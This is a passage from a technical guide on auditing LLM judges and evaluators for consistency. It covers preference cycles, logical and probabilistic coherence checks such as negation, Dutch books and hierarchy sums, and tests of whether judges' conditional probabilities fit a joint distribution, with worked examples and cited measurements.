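Gupta and Kumar write in one place that the pattern is not random noise and in another that the violations are "sparse noise". A noise floor computed from the three repeats could help settle which description is right. Gupta and Kumar recommend reporting the share of documents with a cycle as well as the average rate, which is sensible as long as each figure appears with its noise floor. The documents with the most cycles are also good candidates for human review.

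Asking a judge to reason before it answers has had mixed effects. In Liu and colleagues' tests on summaries, it reduced the share of cycle-free sets of five from 94.8% to 74.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 93.1% to 79.4% for Deepseek-chat-v2. In Xu and colleagues' tests, reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the newer gpt-oss-120b became more consistent as its reasoning effort rose. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone using a newer one needs to measure its consistency at the reasoning setting they will use in practice.

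### Scores that disagree with comparisons

One way to avoid cycles is to have the judge score each answer separately, since scores can always be ranked. The auditor can still check whether that ranking agrees with the judge's pairwise verdicts.

Wang and colleagues checked whether models' scores agreed with their pairwise comparisons for 10,800 pairs of answers. They counted a conflict if the higher-scoring answer did not win the comparison, or if the scores were equal and the comparison had a winner. On a five-point scale, the conflict rate was 28.0% for GPT-4o, 23.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 36.7% for Llama 3.2 3B.

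Some of these conflicts come from rounding. If one answer deserves 3.6 and another 4.4, both get a 4, and a comparison that prefers the second is right. Wang and colleagues therefore had the judge score on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. This reduced the conflict rate to 22.6% for GPT-4o and 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-4o, rounding may explain less than half of the conflicts.

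Feng and colleagues instead report how often scores and comparisons agree. GPT-5-Chat's agreement rate was 77.7% on the easy set and 41.5% on the hard one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 68.5% and 32.5%. Gemini failed far fewer order swaps than GPT-5-Chat, but its comparisons agreed less often with its scores, so a judge that does well on one check may do poorly on the other.

An auditor should separate pairs where the scores and the comparison favour different answers from pairs where only one method gives a tie. Only the first kind is a direct contradiction, and only if both prompts ask about the same thing. A judge that scores helpfulness but compares overall quality can favour different answers without making a mistake.

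### Must a cycle be an error?

Feng and colleagues treat the number of verdicts that would have to change as a lower bound on the number of errors. That holds only if the correct verdicts form a ranking, possibly with ties. They do if the question is which summary has fewer factual mistakes, because each summary has some number of mistakes and numbers can't form a cycle. "Which answer is better?" is harder, because it may involve several criteria. Suppose three answers rank as follows:

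| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

Someone who prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if they judge every criterion correctly. Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in 1785, with voters in place of criteria. A group of reviewers deciding by majority can therefore produce a cycle even when each reviewer's own ranking is consistent.

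Xu and colleagues suggest that judges produce cycles when answers are of similar quality, and they note that cycles in human preferences would limit how closely any ranking could match them. Feng and colleagues think that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. When they had the judge write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair, order failures fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed to make the judgments consistent fell by 11.0%. Fixed criteria clearly helped, but order failures account for most of the changes needed, so the experiment provides little evidence about cycles.

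I think noise is the more likely explanation for most of the published cycles. Gupta and Kumar's judges compared summaries on one criterion at a time, which leaves less room for trade-offs, and still produced cycles. The cycles were rare enough that a small amount of noise could explain them. But we can't conclude from an average rate that a particular cycle is noise.

To check whether a cycle is noise, the auditor can repeat the three comparisons about ten times in each order. A cycle that appears in only some of the repeats is noise. If it persists, the auditor can then ask for a verdict on each criterion separately. If the verdicts form a ranking on every criterion and a cycle only when the criteria are combined, this suggests a trade-off like the one in the table.

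A stable cycle of this kind may be harmless if people use the judge only to choose between two answers. It is a failure if the verdicts are used to build a leaderboard or a training reward, because those need a single ranking and a cycle doesn't provide one. The usual fix is to give each criterion a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. This makes cycles impossible, but someone has to decide how much accuracy should count relative to brevity.

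## Checking labels and probabilities tied together by logic

The main consistency rule for a ranking is that preferences never run in a circle. True/false statements constrain each other in more ways, because one statement can deny, imply or restate another, or combine it with a third. Each of these links rules out certain combinations of labels, and an auditor counts how often the evaluator produces a ruled-out combination.

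### Counting forbidden combinations

| Link | Items | Forbidden labels | Violation rate of coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A, not A | true–true, false–false | 50% |
| Implication | A, B (A implies B) | true–false | 50% of the pairs with A labelled true, 25% of all pairs |
| Equivalence | A, B (same meaning) | true–false, false–true | 50% |
| Conjunction | A, B, "A and B" | true–true–false, true–false–true, false–true–true, false–false–true | 50% |

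An evaluator that labels every statement true, or every statement false, breaks all the negation rules and none of the others. An audit should report each of the four kinds of link separately, because a pooled rate would depend largely on the proportion of each kind.

Every linked set counts as a check for negation, equivalence and conjunction. An implication from A to B counts only when the evaluator labels A true. If the evaluator labels A true in 200 of 1,000 pairs, and labels B false in 20 of those 200, the violation rate is 10% (20/200), not 2% (20/1,000).

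The rule also implies that if B is false, A must be false too. If the evaluator labels B false in 500 of the pairs, the same 20 violations give a rate of 4%. Both figures are correct, but auditors have to state which one they use. They should also report the number of pairs in the rate's denominator, because it depends on the evaluator's own labels.

For a conjunction, it helps to count the two kinds of violation separately. In three of the four forbidden combinations, the evaluator labels "A and B" true but labels at least one part false, which may mean that it accepts compound statements without checking every part. In the fourth, it labels both parts true but the whole false, which may mean that it applies a stricter standard to longer statements.

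All of this assumes that the evaluator judges whether each statement is true. If it instead judges whether a text proves each statement, false–false is no longer a violation, since the text may prove neither the statement nor its negation. Only true–true is still a violation, and an evaluator can avoid it by answering no to everything.

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, found a model that came close to doing so. They tested four small models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 204 logic problems. For each problem, they summed the model's probabilities of answering yes to a conclusion and yes to its negation, and counted any excess over 1 as a violation. Qwen2.5-3B had the lowest average excess, 0.025, but its sum averaged only 0.115, and it reached a firm verdict on 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B's sum averaged 1.698, with a violation on every problem. An audit that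 reports the sum alongside the violation will show whether a model tends to answer no to both a conclusion and its negation, or yes to both.

Negation can also be used to test pairwise judges. Liu and colleagues in effect asked which item was worse instead of which was better, and checked whether the verdict reversed. Of two models from 2024 judging the coherence of summaries, Deepseek-chat-v2 reversed its verdict in 84.9% of cases, but Llama 3 8B did so in only 48.9%, which is no better than chance. A judge that missed the negation would score zero, as would one that always picked the first answer, so the auditor also needs to swap the order of the items to tell these two faults apart.

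### "Not" and "if" in current models

Newer models do better on negation and implication, though not uniformly. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of questions, each stating one logic problem in several forms. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families and GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. GPT-5.4 did worst on nested negation, where one "not" falls inside another, with only 50% consistency. Reasoning before answering helped with nested negation but caused new failures on questions about "all" and "some", and the overall figure stayed at 86.6%.

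Some of the difficulty may come from what "not" means in ordinary English. Logic programming has several definitions of negation, and *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests whether models can follow the one they are given. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed all four definitions without a mistake, while the older o4-mini scored between 81% and 100%. But these are different models from GPT-5.4 and were working on formal programs, so the result doesn't show that giving GPT-5.4 a definition would have helped.

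Wording matters even when the meaning stays the same. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy for the same negation written as a prefix and with the word "not". An audit that uses "unlikely" in some questions and "not likely" in others therefore tests sensitivity to wording as well as consistency. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, chose the form "Is it true that the label is not X?" because people can take "Is the label not X?" as a leading question.

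*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) covers three model families, including Gemma 3, and finds that larger models often did worse than smaller ones on implication. All three families scored low on negation. These results come from the probabilities the models gave to particular words, and the same models' written verdicts could be quite different.

### From labels to probabilities

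When an evaluator gives probabilities, the logical rules become equations and inequalities. A statement and its negation must sum to 1, equivalent statements must have the same probability, and if A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B. For a conjunction, let a and b be the stated probabilities of A and B. Then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens. The lower limit holds because two events must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 1. If rain has a probability of 0.7 and wind 0.6, the sum is 1.3, so the probability of both must be at least 0.3. Any answer from 0.3 to 0.6 passes.

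How much this check can reveal depends on a and b. For two events at 0.5, anything from 0 to 0.5 passes. For events at 0.95 and 0.5, the range is only 0.45 to 0.5. The range is always as wide as the distance between 0 or 1 and whichever of the two probabilities is closest to them. An auditor who also asks for the probability of "A or B" can remove the slack, because the four answers must satisfy an exact equation:

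P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

If the subcategories in a label hierarchy cover their parent completely and don't overlap, their probabilities must sum to the parent's. A comment can be both a threat and an insult, so the probabilities of "threat" and "insult" can correctly sum to more than that of "toxic". The only requirement in that case is that neither exceeds the probability of "toxic". Conditional probabilities can also be inconsistent with one another, meaning that no joint distribution fits them all. The next section covers this problem.

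### Betting against the evaluator

A gap of 0.1 in one of these rules is hard to compare with a gap of 0.1 in another, so Paleka and colleagues measure each gap by how much money a bettor could make from it.

Suppose an evaluator gives probability 0.55 to A and 0.55 to its negation, and these are used as the prices at which it trades tickets that pay 1 if their event happens. A bettor who sells it one ticket on each event collects 1.10 and pays out 1 whether or not A happens. A set of bets that wins in every outcome is called a Dutch book. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities fit no joint distribution.

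Selling ten tickets of each kind would bring ten times the profit. As *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out, a Dutch book therefore shows only whether there is a violation, and measuring its size requires a limit on the betting. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) limits the total amount staked. Paleka and colleagues instead let the price move as the bettor trades. In their market, a bettor who moves the price of a statement from p₀ to p earns log(p / p₀) if the statement turns out true and log((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)) if false, using natural logarithms.

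When A and its negation are both priced at 0.55, the bettor does best by moving both prices to 0.5. If A happens, the bettor loses 0.0953 on A, since log(0.5 / 0.55) = −0.0953, and gains log(0.5 / 0.45) = 0.1054 on its negation, for a profit of about 0.01. If A doesn't happen, the loss and gain swap, so the profit is the same. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the guaranteed profit reaches 0.01, as it does here.

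For any stated values a and b, the bettor moves A to some price p and its negation to 1 − p, choosing p so that both outcomes pay the same. Solving for p and substituting it back gives the profit:

−2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

If a and b sum to 1, the terms inside the logarithm also sum to 1 and the profit is zero. The next table compares this metric with the plain gap and with the profit when the total stake can't exceed 1.

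| Stated P(A) and P(not A) | Gap from 1 | Paleka metric | Profit with stakes capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The metric depends on ratios, so it gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. In the first row, the two answers imply a 55% and a 45% chance of A, a ratio of about 1.2. In the second row, they imply an 11% and a 1% chance that A won't happen, a ratio of 11.

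That makes sense for an evaluator whose small probabilities matter, such as one that estimates the chance that a message is dangerous. But it also means that 1.00 and 0.01 fail the check, although an evaluator that reports two decimals could hardly come closer without being exact. If an evaluator gives 1.00 to both statements, the metric is infinite. A simple precaution is to move all probabilities into the range 0.01 to 0.99 before computing the metric, as Li, He and Li do for their own logarithmic measure, and to report the plain gap as well.

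### What forecasting models score

Paleka and colleagues started from two sets of forecasting questions. The first had 242 questions from the websites Metaculus and Manifold, all resolved between May and August 2024. The second had 1,000 of the questions that a language model wrote from news articles. The model changed key names in some questions so that the answer wouldn't nearly always be yes. From the two sets, the team built 500 groups of linked questions for each of their ten rules and asked the forecaster every question separately.

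The forecasters were all 2024 models. The table shows failure rates on eight of the ten checks for o1-mini, which was one of the better reasoning models at the time.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 65% | 57% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 63% |
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| "A or B" within its bounds | 48% | 48% |
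| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Implication | 27% | 18% |
| "A and B" within its bounds | 24% | 23% |

Implication and the bounds on "A and B" have the lowest failure rates, partly because inequalities leave room for error. Negation and paraphrase fail at similar rates. Both checks compare two estimates of a single probability, and the metric treats them alike, so negation should have failed clearly more often than paraphrase if the word "not" had caused many of the failures. Most of these failures probably come from rewording or run-to-run variation, but the experiment didn't include a noise floor that could separate the two.

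Results on newer models are mixed. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports the same checks for Qwen3-8B before and after training it to forecast. After training, the average profit fell from 0.010 to 0.003 for implication violations but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 for negation violations. Giving 60% to both a statement and its negation yields a profit of about 0.04, and giving both 62% yields about 0.06. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models tested on the Prophet Arena forecasting benchmark did very well on two easier checks, one for implications and one for mutually exclusive outcomes.

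Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in each of four ranges or in any combination of them. They asked each of the 14 questions in its own session so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, which is 0.0334 too much. They capped the total stake at 1, and splitting that stake equally across three bets at the model's probabilities guarantees a profit of a third of the excess, about 0.011.

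This profit is also the size of the smallest adjustment that makes the answers coherent, where an adjustment's size is the largest change to any single probability. The average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, both released in 2025. So to make Mistral's 14 answers coherent, at least one of them typically had to change by about 20 percentage points.

Even GPT-OSS-120B did worse when the questions had more links. Adding 16 joint questions about two stocks raised its average profit, the measure of incoherence, by 0.0024, which is more than its whole score on the basic test. Some increase was to be expected because extra questions can never lower this measure, but incoherence also rose with richer links when the number of questions stayed the same. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold, so a good score under one prompt is weak evidence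 of a good score under another.

### Negation in models that return probabilities

In September 2026, Li, He and Li published tests of Jev, a model from TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In some items, for example, one sentence could entail another, contradict it or do neither. For each label, they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which made 480 pairs of questions. They obtained Qwen's probabilities both by asking for a number and by reading how likely "yes" and "no" were as the first word of its answer.

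| Evaluator | Average gap from 1 | Gap above 0.1 | Same answer to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.064 | 19.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | 0.122 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first word | 0.293 | 66.5% | 41.7% |

The last column is the violation rate a user would see after turning the probabilities into labels at 0.5. Qwen's rate is 3.5 times as high with one method as with the other, so an audit has to use the same method as the application. When Li, He and Li read the first word of its answers, Qwen answered no to both questions in 196 pairs. Qwen's probabilities were also too low when the question asked whether the label was "either Y or Z", so the word "not" was not the main cause.

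Jev's gaps were about five times what its run-to-run variation would produce, so noise explains only a small part of them. Jev was biased towards yes. It gave single labels an average probability of 0.380 when the average should have been a third, and the three probabilities summed to 1.14. GPT-5 may be more consistent, since Li, He and Li cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

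In comparisons like these, a more confident model can look more coherent without being any better, because two answers near 0 and 1 leave little room for a gap. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) warns that part of the apparent gain from larger models comes from confident but degenerate answers, which a betting measure can't detect by itself. Li, He and Li therefore also compared Jev and Qwen on the pairs to which both gave similar probabilities, and Jev's gaps were still smaller than those from Qwen's first-word probabilities.

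### Do the subcategories add up?

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested the hierarchy rule on Jev and on Laya, a classifier with about 421 million parameters that Joy ran locally. The 2,500 inputs came from one dataset of factual questions (TREC) and two of requests to a digital assistant (CLINC150 and MASSIVE). Each dataset has 50 to 150 specific labels, grouped into 6 to 18 categories. Joy asked each model to choose among the categories, and separately among all the specific labels, then added up the label probabilities within each category.

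The parent gap is the share of probability that would have to move between categories for the model's direct category probabilities to match the sums of its specific-label probabilities. If a model gives "travel" 0.7 and "banking" 0.3 when asked directly, but the specific labels in each category sum to 0.5, the gap is 0.2. The other columns use the same measure to show how far the specific-label probabilities moved when Joy reordered the options or repeated the request unchanged, using 30 inputs from each dataset.

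| Model and dataset | Parent gap | Options reordered | Request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, TREC | 0.219 | 0.168 | 0.042 |
| Jev, CLINC150 | 0.349 | 0.062 | 0.017 |
| Jev, MASSIVE | 0.257 | 0.069 | 0.016 |
| Laya, TREC | 0.424 | 0.491 | not tested |
| Laya, CLINC150 | 0.587 | 0.554 | not tested |
| Laya, MASSIVE | 0.689 | 0.450 | not tested |

On the two assistant datasets, Jev's gaps are far larger than the effect of either repetition or order. Laya's gaps are harder to interpret because reordering the options changed its probabilities about as much as switching between labels and categories did. Its gaps may therefore have little to do with the hierarchy.

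The two routes can also lead to different decisions. Joy rebuilt each label's probability by multiplying the category's probability by the label's probability within that category. On CLINC150, choosing the label with the highest rebuilt probability lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%.

Some of Jev's gap may come from the category names. Given the request "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev put a probability of 1.00 on the correct label, "pay bill". The dataset files that label under "banking", but when asked for the category, Jev chose "utility" and gave "banking" a probability of zero. A person who saw only the names might well do the same, because the question doesn't define the categories. Li, He and Li avoided this problem by defining all the labels in every question. In a hierarchy, an auditor can list each category's labels next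 to its name and ask again. Any gap that remains is better evidence against the model.

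## Checking judgements that depend on other judgements

Evaluators often see more than the item they have to label. A moderation tool may show a judge a reply along with the label of the comment above it. A grading tool may put ten criteria in one prompt, so the judge has already written nine verdicts when it reaches the last. The judge's answers are then conditional on other labels. Conditional probabilities are compatible if they can all be derived from one joint distribution. A judge's conditional probabilities may be incompatible even when each one looks sensible.

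### Why the probabilities may not fit together

Suppose a judge labels two comments. Let A mean that the first is toxic and B that the second is. A joint distribution over A and B has four probabilities that sum to 1, so only three can be chosen freely. But a judge that sees one label and estimates the other can give four separate answers, P(A | B), P(A | not B), P(B | A) and P(B | not A), and some combinations of these don't fit any joint distribution. With n comments, a judge that estimates each label after seeing all the others can give n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ separate answers, while a joint distribution has 2ⁿ − 1 free numbers. For ten comments, that is 5,120 answers and 1,023 free numbers.

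Training doesn't usually make a model's conditional probabilities compatible with each other. They would be compatible if the model had learned the true probabilities exactly, because the true probabilities come from a joint distribution. But real models only approximate them, and ordinary training never compares the model's answer about A given B with its answer about B given A.

Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, measured this problem in models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides. One example used a sentence about "brown cats" and the alternatives "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". These give eight conditional probabilities, any seven of which determine the eighth. Over 7,431 such sets, the value calculated from seven probabilities typically differed from the model's own value for the eighth by a factor of 2.3 for the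 smaller of two RoBERTa models and 2.2 for the larger.

Young and colleagues also point out that a model trained only to predict the next word can't contradict itself in this way, because it gives exactly as many conditional probabilities as a joint distribution needs. Most judges are now models of this kind, but the guarantee covers only the continuation of a single text, and asking about A with B's label in the prompt and then about B with A's label takes two prompts. In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) had models fill two gaps in a sentence in both orders and compared the resulting joint probabilities. The next-word models of the time had larger discrepancies than the masked ones, and their discrepancies grew with model size.

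### Comparing the odds ratios

For two binary labels, one comparison decides whether a joint distribution exists. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). In a joint distribution, the odds of A are P(A, B) / P(not A, B) when B is true and P(A, not B) / P(not A, not B) when it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

P(A, B) × P(not A, not B) / [P(not A, B) × P(A, not B)]

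Swapping A and B leaves this formula unchanged, so learning B must multiply the odds of A by the same factor that learning A multiplies the odds of B by.

Let A mean that the first of two comments is toxic, and B that the second is. Suppose a judge gives P(A | B) = 0.8 and P(A | not B) = 0.4. The odds of A are then 4 and 2/3, a ratio of 6. The judge also gives P(B | A) = 0.6 and P(B | not A) = 0.5, so the odds of B are 1.5 and 1, a ratio of 1.5. No joint distribution has these four conditionals, because the two ratios would have to be equal. If P(B | not A) were 0.2, both ratios would be 6, and the joint probabilities would be 12/35 that both comments are toxic, 8/35 that only the first is, 3/35 that only the second is and 12/35 that neither is.

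A judge that ignored the other comment's label would also pass, with a ratio of 1 in both directions, even if the two labels were closely related.

### The symmetry test

To audit a judge this way, the auditor puts the texts of two linked items, i and j, in the prompt. The judge estimates the probability that i is toxic, first with j labelled toxic and then with j labelled not toxic. The difference between the two log-odds measures how far j's label shifts the judgement of i. The auditor then swaps the roles to measure how far i's label shifts the judgement of j. The two shifts are equal if the conditionals are compatible. In the example above, they are ln 6 = 1.79 and ln 1.5 = 0.41, a gap of 1.39.

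Only the labels and the question should change between prompts. If the item being asked about always comes first, an order effect can look like an asymmetry. The prompt should also state that the label shown is correct. If the judge treats one label as an expert's and the other as a careless rater's, it can reasonably weight them differently, and the symmetry rule doesn't apply.

The auditor estimates the noise floor by measuring the same shift twice in separate runs. The evaluator's own probabilities are better where they are available. If it returns only labels, the auditor can estimate each probability from repeated runs, but this takes many runs. In the example, 100 runs of each of the four prompts give the gap a standard error of 0.43, which is small enough to detect a gap of 1.39. With 20 runs of each, the standard error is 0.96, which is too large. Repetition also fails for an evaluator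 that almost always gives the same verdict, because an observed frequency of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds.

Across many pairs, the auditor should average the absolute gaps, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. Wagner and colleagues tested whether the gaps lean in one direction, so a model with large but evenly balanced gaps would pass. Such a test makes sense only if the two items in a pair have different roles, as with a comment and its reply, where the auditor may want to know whether the comment's label sways the judge more than the reply's label does.

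### The locality test

The second procedure flips the label of an item outside the neighbourhood. In a chain of three comments, where each replies to the one before, the auditor holds the second comment's label fixed, flips the first comment's label and measures the shift in the log-odds of the third comment's label. If locality of judgement holds, the shift is zero, so a shift larger than the noise floor refutes locality.

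The prompt has to include all the neighbours' labels. Otherwise the first comment's label could affect the third through the judge's estimate of the second, without violating locality. Flipping a label is a cleaner test than adding or removing an item, because adding or removing one changes the length of the prompt and the position of everything after it. The same method works for a verifier that reads one step of an argument along with the earlier steps.

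Violating locality can be reasonable when the prompt doesn't define "toxic", because the labels on unrelated comments then indicate how strict to be. The auditor can largely remove this justification by putting a full definition and a few labelled examples in every prompt. If changing the unrelated labels still shifts the judgement, the shift is harder to defend. Finding no shift is weaker evidence, since some other unrelated item might still have an effect.

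### What context does to judges

Few measurements of current judges have been published. The available studies change what else is in the prompt, so they are closer to locality tests. None reverses the roles of two items, which the symmetry test requires.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. In its experiments, judges checked answers against lists of up to ten criteria, either one criterion per call or all in one call. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of conversations. The two figures are consistent, since ten independent criteria that each matched 88.7% of the time would all match about 30% of the time. The test split has only 50 conversations, so the 36% has a margin of error of about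 13 points either way.

Noise can't explain much of this, because every model agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the evaluation. They also added criteria from unrelated conversations, which comes close to a locality test. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, all of Qwen3-32B's scores stayed the same in only 20% of cases. The judge therefore isn't local, though either the content of the extra criteria or the longer prompt could have changed its scores.

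A judge that isn't local may be no less accurate than one that is. Qwen3-32B agreed with the reference model, GPT-4.1, 83.0% of the time with separate calls and 81.5% with one call. The smaller Qwen3-8B did better with one call, agreeing 77.3% of the time compared with 72.9% for separate calls. These models date from 2025. The study also covers Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, whose verdicts all matched in only 8% of HealthBench conversations.

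A criterion's score can also depend on its place in the list of criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found a statistically significant effect of position in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

Seeing an earlier score can also shift a judge's rating. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a score for an earlier attempt, which was actually a random number below 4. Compared with a prompt without this information, the average rating fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, which could be due to chance. In a separate test on business data with human labels, showing a wrong earlier label changed 10.2% of correct judgements to that label.

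These earlier scores belonged to the same item, so this is not quite a test of neighbours. The presence of an earlier score strongly affected GPT-4.1's judgements, but its value had much less effect within the range tested. A test of neighbours that only changes a label's value could miss such an effect, so the auditor should add a condition with no label.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides more reassuring evidence. It compared separate and combined calls for GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 combinations of text and criterion. The main conclusions about the judges' accuracy and shared errors were the same with either method. But overall accuracy can stay similar when verdicts change in both directions, so the result doesn't establish that these judges are local.

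Judging each criterion in a separate call is the simplest remedy, since a verdict can't depend on a criterion that isn't in the prompt. *Autorubric* (2026), the software that Rao and Callison-Burch used, does this by default. In their runs, separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests as combined calls but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, because the judge writes a verdict on each criterion either way.

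Sometimes the dependence is intentional. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes showing the judge another answer with its score so that it uses the scale consistently. An auditor can treat that example as part of the instructions if it is the same for every item being compared.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) give a reason to expect small violations. They trained classifiers to read probabilities from the internal states of 12 models, for single statements and for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". The probabilities were seldom exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment needed to make them coherent was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. Their check uses only one direction, P given x, along with the probabilities of P and x, so a model could pass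 it and still fail the symmetry test.

### Relabelling items in turn

When a program uses incompatible conditionals to revise a set of labels, the result depends on the order in which it visits the items. A dependency network is a collection of conditionals, one for each item given the others, that need not come from a joint distribution. Pseudo-Gibbs sampling visits the items in turn and draws a new label for each from its conditional. If the conditionals are compatible, this is ordinary Gibbs sampling, and after enough rounds the labels follow the joint distribution.

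The incompatible judge from the example shows how. After many rounds, these are the shares of each combination, depending on which label the program drew last:

| Labels | A drawn last | B drawn last |
|---|---|---|
| Both toxic | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Only the first toxic | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Only the second toxic | 11.25% | 18.75% |
| Neither toxic | 26.25% | 18.75% |

The odds ratio is 6 in the first column and 1.5 in the second, so how strongly the labels seem to be related depends on which item is drawn last. The share of toxic labels doesn't show this difference, because it is the same in both columns (62.5% for the first comment and 56.25% for the second). Redrawing a randomly chosen item at each step converges to the average of the two columns. This average is reproducible, but its conditionals still don't match the judge's.

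Many programs choose the more likely label at each step instead of drawing one at random. The order of revision can then change the result even if the conditionals are compatible. In the compatible version of the example, where P(B | not A) = 0.2, a program might start with only the first comment labelled toxic. If it revises the first comment first, it relabels that comment not toxic because P(A | not B) = 0.4, and the process stops with neither comment labelled toxic. If it revises the second comment first, it relabels that comment toxic because P(B | A) = 0.6, and the process stops with both labelled toxic.

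The process at least stops when the conditionals are compatible, because every change raises the joint probability, but it can continue forever when they are incompatible. For example, if the judge tends to give A the same label as B, but B the opposite label to A, each revision triggers another. If an auditor sees labels cycle this way with the noise removed, they can conclude that the conditionals are incompatible without measuring any odds ratios.

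### Why conditional log-probabilities don't add up to a likelihood

A complete labelling can be scored by adding up the judge's log-probability for each label given all the others. This sum isn't the log-probability of the labelling, even when the conditionals are compatible. It is the logarithm of what the statistician Julian Besag named the pseudo-likelihood in the 1970s. The pseudo-likelihood is useful for fitting some models, and methods that search for labels that predict one another well use a similar score.

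For two items, the chain rule gives P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A), which uses the link between them once. The pseudo-likelihood multiplies P(A | B) by P(B | A), which uses the link twice and so exaggerates how strongly the labels go together. In the compatible example, the score for both items being toxic is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, but the true probability is 12/35, or about 0.34. The scores for the four possible label pairs add up to 1.16. Dividing by that total makes them add up to 1 but leaves the odds ratio at 36, the square of the correct value.

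Pseudo-likelihood can also choose the wrong labelling. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.35 that only the second comment is toxic, 0.30 that both are, 0.30 that neither is and 0.05 that only the first is. The most likely labelling is "only the second", and its pseudo-likelihood is 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29. The labellings "both" and "neither" each score higher, at 0.46 × 0.86 = 0.40.

*Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (Torroba Hennigen and Kim, 2023) compares ways of building a joint distribution for two adjacent hidden words in image captions, using the masked model BERT. Multiplying the model's two conditionals gave a perplexity of 126, worse than the 75 from treating the words as independent (lower perplexity means better predictions). A third method, which looks for the joint distribution whose conditionals are closest to the model's, gave 22.

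### Finding the closest joint distribution

Finding the closest joint distribution is called projection. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. In the incompatible example, with equal weight on all four conditionals, the closest joint distribution has P(A | B) = 0.72, P(A | not B) = 0.48, P(B | A) = 0.68 and P(B | not A) = 0.42. Each answer moves by about 0.08, and the odds ratio is 2.9 in both directions.

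The size of that movement is a useful summary of how incompatible a judge is. For two labels it is easy to compute, but larger problems are hard even to check. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, considers two groups of labels, x and y, and a model that gives the probability of either group given the other. If no probability is zero, the conditionals are compatible exactly when every choice of two values of x and two of y satisfies

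P(x₁ | y₁) P(y₁ | x₂) P(x₂ | y₂) P(y₂ | x₁) = P(y₁ | x₁) P(x₁ | y₂) P(y₂ | x₂) P(x₂ | y₁)

When each group has one binary label, this is the odds-ratio rule. In the incompatible example, the left side is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096 and the right side is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.024.

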